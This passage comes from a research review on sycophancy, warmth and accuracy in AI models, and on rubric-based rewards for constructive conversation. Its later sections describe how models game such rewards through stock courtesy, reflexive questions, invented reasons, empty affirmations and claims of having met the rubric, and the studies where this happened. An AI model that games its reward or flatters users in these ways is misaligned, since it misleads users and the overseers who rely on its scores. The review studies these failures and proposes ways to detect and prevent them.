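| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warmth added almost nothing to the loss of accuracy here. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversations and did not become less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, and imitating so many old ChatGPT replies may have reduced accuracy enough to hide a smaller effect of tone.

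Their title also claims more than their results support. In a second experiment, they used training data that matched the tests more closely, and either made every reply warm or matched the tone to the task. With uniformly warm replies, accuracy on the three factual tests barely changed. But all three models scored lower, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. With the tone matched to the task, those scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. Uniform warmth may therefore have little effect on models' knowledge but still make them less willing to contradict people.

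Both studies used models much less capable than today's best. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted "validating language" as part of warmth, so their training may have taught models to agree with users as well as to sound kind.

### Measuring warmth and agreement separately

Some measures of sycophancy have the same problem. Cheng, Yu and colleagues define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain. They compared how eight models and people answered 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They used indirect language in 87% (people, 20%) and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% (people, 60%). Accepting a false premise is a substantive error, but emotional validation such as "It's understandable to feel anxious" may be kind and true.

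Validation is also a poor measure of how sycophantic a reply is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested "soft" and "hard" sycophantic personas, and both validated the user in 94% of replies. But the soft persona accepted the user's framing 59% of the time, compared with 72% for the hard one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and agreement independently in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. On a seven-point scale, endorsement raised their belief that they were in the right by about 2 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 1.3. Style had no significant effect on either.

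So agreement, not a friendly tone, distorted people's judgment. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, because they studied whether training a model to be warm makes it agree more often, while this experiment fixed in advance what each reply endorsed.

Warmth and agreement don't have to go together in models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small models play characters of varying agreeableness, and in nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training that made models safer while their measured warmth rose.

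*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test of both qualities. A language model plays a user who presses for a particular answer over five messages, and a judge scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and coldness. Sycophancy includes giving in without new evidence. Coldness includes ignoring or distorting what the user shared and overriding the user's choices. The judge agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. The table gives the failure rates of two of the eight models under different system prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

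| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Puts accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Asks for accuracy and acknowledgment | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The prompt that put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic but also colder, significantly so in five. The prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and kept much of the reduction in sycophancy. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt by hand against their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Most of the sycophancy appeared after the first reply.

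### What users like and what serves them

Developers can't rely on users' ratings to settle these conflicts, because the ratings don't measure helpfulness well. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), people rated replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to make amends.

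These people's preferences conflicted with their interests only if they were in the wrong. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong. In the real ones, people told the chatbot only their own side, so some of those it criticized may have been right not to apologize. The studies also lacked a neutral comparison, so the differences they found combine the effects of endorsement and criticism.

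Participants in Kim and colleagues' political experiment were also least satisfied with chatbots that disagreed with them. In the conversations on veganism, Brexit and vaccination, ratings of the chat barely correlated with open-mindedness. Training on ratings may therefore remove disagreement that benefits users.

Clarifying questions fare better. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered them felt better understood and more satisfied, so the delay evidently didn't annoy them much. But they didn't rate the answers significantly more useful (5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 without questions). They also felt less need to double-check the assistant's work, which is a benefit only if the work is better. Otherwise, feeling understood may lead people to miss mistakes.

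### A false belief about heart attacks

Suppose a user writes, "Dad has a bad heart and lives alone. I've told him that coughing hard will stop a heart attack. That's right, isn't it?" An assistant could reply in any of these ways.

- **Blunt:** "No, coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, because it can't clear the blocked artery. If he gets chest pain, he should call an ambulance straight away."
- **Concern first:** "You're worried that he'd be on his own with nothing he could do. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, because it can't clear the blocked artery. What he can do is call an ambulance straight away if he gets chest pain."
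- **Balanced:** "I understand, and that's an interesting point. Some people believe coughing helps, while many doctors are sceptical. Perhaps you could talk it over together. Where did you hear about it?"

The balanced reply is plausible. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the warmth study (2026), a warm model, asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, calls coughing "an interesting response", while most models call the idea a hoax.

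On scales from 1 to 4, a rater who goes by the wording might give these scores.

| Reply | Reasoning | Civility | Curiosity | Acknowledgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Concern first | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Balanced | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |

The balanced reply wins, although it could lead to the father's death. Each sentence in it is defensible, but the reply as a whole lets the user keep believing that coughing helps. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, and this user is already asking for approval.

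The reply that starts with the user's concern serves the user best, because it gives the same facts as the blunt reply and explains them as an answer to that concern. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* cites online experiments by Holford and colleagues in which vaccine-hesitant people judged a simulated doctor's replies. Empathetic corrections earned the doctor more trust and openness than corrections without empathy. These results are impressions of the doctor, so they don't prove that more people got vaccinated.

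There is also no good reason to fear that mentioning coughing again will strengthen the belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment in which corrections that set myths beside facts had backfired, and did not find the same effect.

If the father were having chest pain now, the blunt reply would be even better with its last sentence first, because the user would need to call an ambulance before reading the rest.

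### Scoring a construct only where it applies

The replies didn't need to ask a question, because nothing the user could add would make coughing work. If the rater leaves out curiosity, the best reply, which starts with the concern, ranks first with an average of 3.67, ahead of the balanced reply at 3.00 and the blunt one at 2.33.

DQI coders already score respect toward counterarguments only when there is a counterargument. Gaebler and colleagues wrote a similar rule into their rubric, so a factual answer doesn't lose points for lacking critical feedback when the user didn't need any. The judge in *FIGS* likewise distinguishes background information from fears and hurts that call for acknowledgment.

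Someone still has to decide when a construct applies, and they should decide from the user's message before reading the replies. Otherwise a judge might count curiosity as relevant only because one reply asked a question. Sorting messages by subject is too crude. Shi and colleagues assigned a professional tone to medical questions and a warm one to emotional support, but the question about the father belongs to both groups. The researchers acknowledge that real messages often mix these needs and suggest choosing the tone for each message.

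Leaving out the irrelevant construct doesn't always fix the ranking either. If the rater gave the balanced reply one more point for reasoning, because it mentions two views, and one more for acknowledgment, the balanced reply would tie with the best reply at 3.67.

### Putting accuracy before manner

Ranking replies by accuracy first prevents this. As on Scudder's lexical scale, the second quality, manner, then matters only between replies that tie on accuracy. One simple version gives a reply 1 point if it answers correctly and clearly and 0 if it doesn't, then adds a manner score that is always below 1. If the manner score is the average of civility and acknowledgment, divided by 5, the example comes out like this.

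| Reply | Accuracy | Manner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Concern first | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The balanced reply now ranks below the blunt one however courteous it is, but the more courteous of the two correct replies still ranks higher. A priority order therefore needn't make a model cold. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* did so because it asked for a neutral register, which discouraged warmth even where warmth wouldn't have reduced accuracy.

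The rule depends on how one defines accuracy. A judge that checks sentences one by one might pass the balanced reply, since none is plainly false. The judge should instead check whether the reply would leave the user with the right belief. Pulipaka and colleagues have a rule that fails a reply if it opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious objection among minor edits.

Accuracy also needs only a few levels. If the judge scored it from 0 to 100, two replies would rarely tie, and a trivial difference in precision would outweigh any amount of contempt for the user.

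A priority order helps less when a question has no agreed answer, such as what the speed limit on Mill Road should be. If every defensible reply gets the same accuracy score, the ranking depends on manner, and the most flattering reply may come first. The judge therefore has to score whether the reply treats the evidence fairly, and judges are much less reliable at that than at checking a fact about heart attacks.

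### Reporting the scores separately

A developer who publishes only a sycophancy score could present the accuracy prompt as a clear improvement, because the increase in coldness shows up only in a separate score. Other researchers have also begun to separate the components of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a language model rate flattery and agreement on different scales. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asks users to rate uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Users can evidently tell an enthusiastic chatbot from one that agrees with everything, since they rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.17 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on uncritical agreement, but only 0.46 higher on excitement.

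Separate scores suit evaluation because readers can apply their own priorities. A company choosing an assistant for a medical helpline might accept some coldness to avoid false reassurance, while one running a writing group might not. For training, the developer still has to rank the qualities by priority or weight their scores. Publishing that choice with the separate scores would let others check which qualities the developer sacrificed.

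## How a model trained on these measures could game them

Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to, because training makes high-scoring replies more likely regardless of why they scored well, and each of the four constructs has surface features that are much easier to produce than the quality itself.

### Choosing a reply by its score

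Suppose a reply's score is the sum of its substance and its surface markers, such as thanks, hedges and extra length. The two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so an average reply scores 0. Substance has a variance of 1 and markers have a variance of 4, so replies differ more in their markers than in their substance. A developer generates many replies and keeps one that scores 5. About one reply in 80 scores at least that high.

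To find how much of the 5 comes from substance, write T for the score S + M, and split S into a part that the score predicts, *b*T, and a remainder, S − *b*T. Choose *b* so that the remainder has zero covariance with the score. Because S and M are independent, the covariance of S with T is simply var(S), so *b* is var(S) divided by var(S) + var(M). With normal distributions, zero covariance makes the remainder independent of the score. Its average is therefore 0 whatever the score is, and

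E[S given S + M = *t*] = *t* × var(S) / (var(S) + var(M)) = 5 × 1/5 = 1

On average, a reply with this score gets 1 point from substance and 4 from markers. About 13% of these replies have less substance than an average reply. An equally rare reply chosen for substance alone would have 2.24 points of substance.

This score isn't unusually bad. It correlates with substance at 0.45, and in the self-reflection experiment the LLM judge's ratings of respect toward counterarguments correlated with people's ratings at 0.49. Choosing by the score still helps, since each extra point brings a fifth of a point of substance, but that gain depends on the assumptions.

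| Change to the example | Expected substance of a reply that scores 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Substance and markers correlate at 0.5 | 1.43 |
| Substance and markers correlate at −0.5 | 0 |
| Markers always add or subtract exactly 2 points | 3 |

A negative correlation is plausible if replies have a length limit, because thanks take up room that could go to reasons. If the correlation is below −0.5, higher-scoring replies have less substance than average. In the last row, the variance of the markers is still 4, but they can add at most 2 points, so the other 3 must come from substance. The opposite happens if markers have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. The highest scores then come almost entirely from markers, and expected substance falls back toward the average.

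The formula also describes choosing among replies a model already writes, but training changes what the model writes. Once thanking people reliably raises the reward, the model can thank everyone, which raises the average of M without changing S.

### Four cheap routes and an empty reply

| Construct | Cheapest way to raise the score | Why a measure gives credit for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invent a reason, or add an irrelevant one | The DQI counts complete inferences without checking whether they are true |
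| Civility | Bland courtesy, such as "Thank you for such a thoughtful comment" | One positive remark earns the DQI's top code for respect |
| Curiosity | A reflexive closing question, such as "What do you think?" | Jigsaw's classifier ignores the conversation around a question |
| Acknowledgment | A stock phrase, such as "I hear you, and that's a fair point" | The receptiveness model never compares the reply with the original statement |

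Researchers have encountered versions of these problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. After the researchers changed the reward, it eventually repeated identical ones. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards an assistant for gaining information, identifies "open-question reward hacking" as a risk. An assistant could ask "Could you tell me more?" and get a long answer containing nothing the task requires. The over-optimized replies reproduced in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) include the closing line "If you have any other questions, don't hesitate to ask."

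A stricter rubric can prevent one way of gaming a measure but allow another. The empathy rubric in *RLVER* (2025) requires more than "I am sorry to hear that." It gives 4 points out of 5 to replies that put unspoken emotions into words, for instance by describing disappointment as "a sense of diminished value". But a model can try to earn those points by inventing an emotion the user doesn't feel.

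Recall the resident who wrote that drivers on Mill Road ignore the limit of 30 and that the council should build a raised crossing. This reply takes all four routes:

"Thank you for such a thoughtful comment. I understand your concern about Mill Road, and you make a fair point. I think the council should consider every option carefully. It would then make a better decision, and residents would find that decision easier to accept. What matters most to you?"

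DQI coders could give the reply a 3 for justification, because it supports a demand with two complete inferences, and the top codes for respect, because it praises the resident's point. The receptiveness model gives higher scores for phrases like "I understand" and "I think". A curiosity classifier would probably give it credit for asking a question. Yet the reply takes no position on the crossing, and with "Mill Road" changed to "the library", it would answer a complaint about opening hours equally well. Scoring a reply by its weakest quality wouldn't catch this one, since it looks good on all of them. A measure of uptake might catch it, because the reply would fit so many other comments, but the model could get around that by mentioning the crossing.

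### Sincerity in parliament and in training

The DQI doesn't measure sincerity, but this does limited damage when researchers use it to study parliaments. Politicians don't speak to please DQI coders, who may read the debate years later, so coders who mistake flattery for respect get wrong results without changing the speeches. In training, the same mistake changes the model's later replies. If "you make a fair point" earns the same reward whether or not the rest of the reply uses the point, the reward doesn't favour replies that use it.

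Members of parliament also face checks outside the text. If an MP offers a compromise insincerely and the other side accepts it, the MP has to vote for it or break a promise in public. An assistant that calls a user's point fair doesn't have to act on that later, and it may tell another user that the opposite point is fair without either of them finding out.

Developers can test such a phrase as they would test an assistant's questions, by changing the resident's argument and checking whether the answer changes too. If the assistant answers every argument with "you make a fair point" and the same advice, it isn't acknowledging what the resident said.

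### Models that learn to satisfy a rubric

Researchers call this problem reward hacking or overoptimization. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against a learned reward and checked the results with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold reward rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with rubrics and LLM judges.

In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same replies to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Greater strictness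 alone could explain why one judge's scores were lower throughout, but not why they began to fall while the other's were still rising.

A better training judge helps, but the rubric itself can be at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a medical model with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its replies with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

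The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. Rubrics for constructive conversation could easily have the same imbalance, because criteria such as "gives a reason", "asks a question" and "acknowledges the concern" all reward including something.

Sometimes a model claims to have done what a measure rewards instead of doing it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that the judge could give high scores to replies that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. The researchers had to regrade such replies with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. A conversational model could do the same by writing "I've carefully considered your view."

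In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much as the selection example does. They planted known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a particular feature. One bonus rewarded phrases that bless the user or wish them well, which are close to bland courtesy. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, ordinary rubric training raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the blessing bonus was added, the score reached only 43.2.

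Models also exploited a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies. When trained on instructions, a model exploited a bonus for certain words around step 116 and a bonus for praising itself around step 478. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful replies, while self-praise was much less common. There were only six such runs, but the pattern is worrying for measures of acknowledgment. People who have understood an argument often say "I see what you mean", so a model could learn the phrase while learning to understand arguments, then later use it without understanding.

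### Evidence from conversational training

A few experiments come closer to constructiveness than the medical rubrics do. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict a person's next reply in everyday conversations. An LLM judge rewarded replies that matched the real one in meaning and included all its information. The judge's scores rose throughout training. But when two people compared the model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, the trained model won none of the comparisons, while the untrained model had won 36.5%. The trained model's replies were long and full of "unnecessary affirmations", although the judge had not been told to reward affirmation. The judge was as small as the model being trained, so a stronger one might have done better.

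Training on real users' reactions can also produce empty courtesy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies users would mark with a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested two versions on live traffic. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the one with a larger weight received 28% more. Helpfulness fell in both versions, and fell further with the larger weight, although the abstract says it held up. When they optimized too hard for hearts, the model added closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, which may be why the model learned to say goodbye.

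The most careful experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), concerns agreement. It trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The chatbot couldn't see which users these were. The experiment varied their share from 0 to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal quarrels. In half of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault.

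The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That share rose by 3 or 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise, which was 11 points for people at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. The chatbot could distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but its threshold for siding with anyone was lower.

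Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotional reactions with ratings from a model that didn't know what the users wanted and wasn't told to reward agreement. When half the users were validation-seekers, endorsement still rose by 13 points among people who asked for honesty, compared with 17 points under the original reward. The bias probably reached the rater through the users' pleased replies, which it could read.

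Training on such scores can work. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (2025) trained a model on AI ratings of the impression a dialogue made, and that model also did best in human evaluation. Such rewards are already in use. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) trained a tutor with a judge that awards one point out of five if the conversation "Stimulates Curiosity".

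None of these experiments used the DQI, the receptiveness model or Jigsaw's classifiers as a reward, so claims about how a model would game those measures are inferences.

| Construct | What experiments have shown | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Models repeated critiques and added more factual claims, including wrong ones | A model trained on justification codes would invent reasons |
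| Civility | Rewards for blessings or hearts produced them at the expense of other qualities | A civility score would produce bland courtesy |
| Curiosity | Researchers have identified generic questions as a risk | A curiosity score would produce reflexive closing questions |
| Acknowledgment | Training produced needless affirmations and more endorsement of people at fault | A receptiveness score would produce stock phrases |

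### Three and a half million comments

Models can also produce what looks like a discussion when there is no constructiveness score to game. For *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) collected 3.5 million comments from Moltbook, a social platform where all the participants are AI agents. About 22,700 agents wrote the comments over three weeks in January and February 2026. Most agents varied their wording from post to post, so they didn't seem to be pasting the same message. But in a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under.

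A comment can discuss a post's topic in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compared meanings. Of the comments that had no words in common with the post, only 29% were meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. Only 5% of all comments replied to another comment. Those replies engaged more. 27% of them shared no content words with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments made directly on a post.

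The study shows that fluent, varied comments can contain little engagement. It doesn't show that training on a score caused this, because nobody knows what instructions the agents' owners gave them, and some may have wanted advertising. Scoring each comment alone would have missed much of the problem. This matters for work such as *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, in which Okuhara and Ito (2025) scored 60 discussions run with Claude 3.5 and concluded that their quality was robust across facilitators' personalities. Participants could get high marks for reasons and respect while mostly talking past each other.

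### Checking the judge

A held-out judge, which plays no part in training, can show when the training judge's scores no longer reflect conversation quality. Developers can then stop training near the peak of the held-out judge's scores. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every reply.

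However, different judges can share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many errors as their strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges counted a requirement as met when only part of it was, gave credit for points that were never stated, and accepted claims that were on the right topic but weren't the exact claim required. A judge that makes the last kind of error might accept the misstatement of the resident's argument about speeding because it is about speeding. A held-out judge should also sometimes work without the rubric, since the rubric misled the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. Even a judge without the rubric may miss the gaming. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an LLM compares general replies, Wang and colleagues' model trained to give blessings scored 10.7, and the one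 trained without the bonus scored 10.6.

Paired edits, which Chen and colleagues used to test judges of overclaiming, can also show whether stock phrases raise a judge's scores. A developer could add "I hear you" to a reply, which should barely change its score for acknowledgment, and then reverse the meaning of the reply's restatement of what the other person said, which should lower the score. Both edits are needed, because a judge that lowers its score after any edit would pass the second. The test covers only the tricks its designers thought of, so developers should repeat it on replies from the trained model, which may have learned others.

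Human audits can find problems nobody anticipated. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 100 comparisons to see that their training had failed. Auditors should read high-scoring replies as well as random ones. In the selection example, markers add nothing on average to a random reply's score, so a random sample would look fine, but they account for most of the score of a reply that scores 5. People also like being agreed with, so auditors should judge disputes they aren't part of and check specific facts, such as whether a restatement is accurate.

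### Changing the reward

Rewarding outcomes works best for clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores a question by how much the user's answer raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct result, so "What matters most to you?" earns nothing if the answer doesn't help. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives credit for questions only when the final answer is correct, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) penalizes questions that are redundant, generic or impossible for the user to answer.

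These methods need a correct answer to check against, which a dispute about a speed limit doesn't have. Reaching a correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Yuan, Mang and colleagues found in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* that models often reach correct solutions through unsound steps, including sudden jumps to the answer. If the outcome measured is how pleased the user is, the heart reactions and the simulated validation-seekers show what a model may learn.

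A minimum threshold gives every reply above a certain score the same reward, so adding a second thank-you to a reply that already passes doesn't increase its reward. *Empathy-R1* (2025) converts its empathy score to pass or fail this way. *Echo-N1* (2025) also trained models for empathetic conversation. It found that a continuous reward led to severe gaming, while pass-or-fail rewards and comparison with a reference answer made training more robust.

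A threshold reduces the incentive to keep adding markers, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. If the developer in the selection example accepts every reply scoring above 1, the accepted replies average about 0.5 points of substance and 2 of markers, the same ratio as before. The model can also still pass in the easiest way, and the empty reply about Mill Road would probably pass a threshold on all four constructs.

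A reward can also penalize padding. The one in *Eat Your Precision*, by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), combines how much of the rubric a reply covers with the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. If three sentences satisfy the same criterion, each gets a third of the credit. A model trained to maximize coverage alone wrote medical replies that beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. Training with the combined reward raised that to 68.0%, and the replies covered about as much in far fewer words. The combined reward would discourage saying thank you three times, but if the rubric asks for acknowledgment, one stock phrase would still count as necessary.

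Yang and colleagues' remedy is to drop a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick always works. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 when they dropped none. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, which could be combined with either method.

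### Using the scores only for evaluation

Developers could use the scores to evaluate finished models but not to train them. This removes the direct pressure on the model to raise its scores, but choosing the highest-scoring version still selects for markers as well as substance. If ten versions' scores varied like those of the replies in the selection example, the highest would be about 3.4 on average, with 0.7 points from substance and 2.7 from markers. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor to block the release of versions that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

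Automated tools that rewrite prompts create the same pressure. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to human ratings. The program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the system gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

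Wahi recommends keeping some test cases out of the process and planting others that no honest answer can pass. For constructive conversation, a trap could be a message that contains no argument, such as a line of random letters. If a model calls it a fair point, its acknowledgments don't depend on what the user wrote. Developers would have to keep the traps secret and replace them regularly, because a model that learned to recognize random letters could keep praising every other message.
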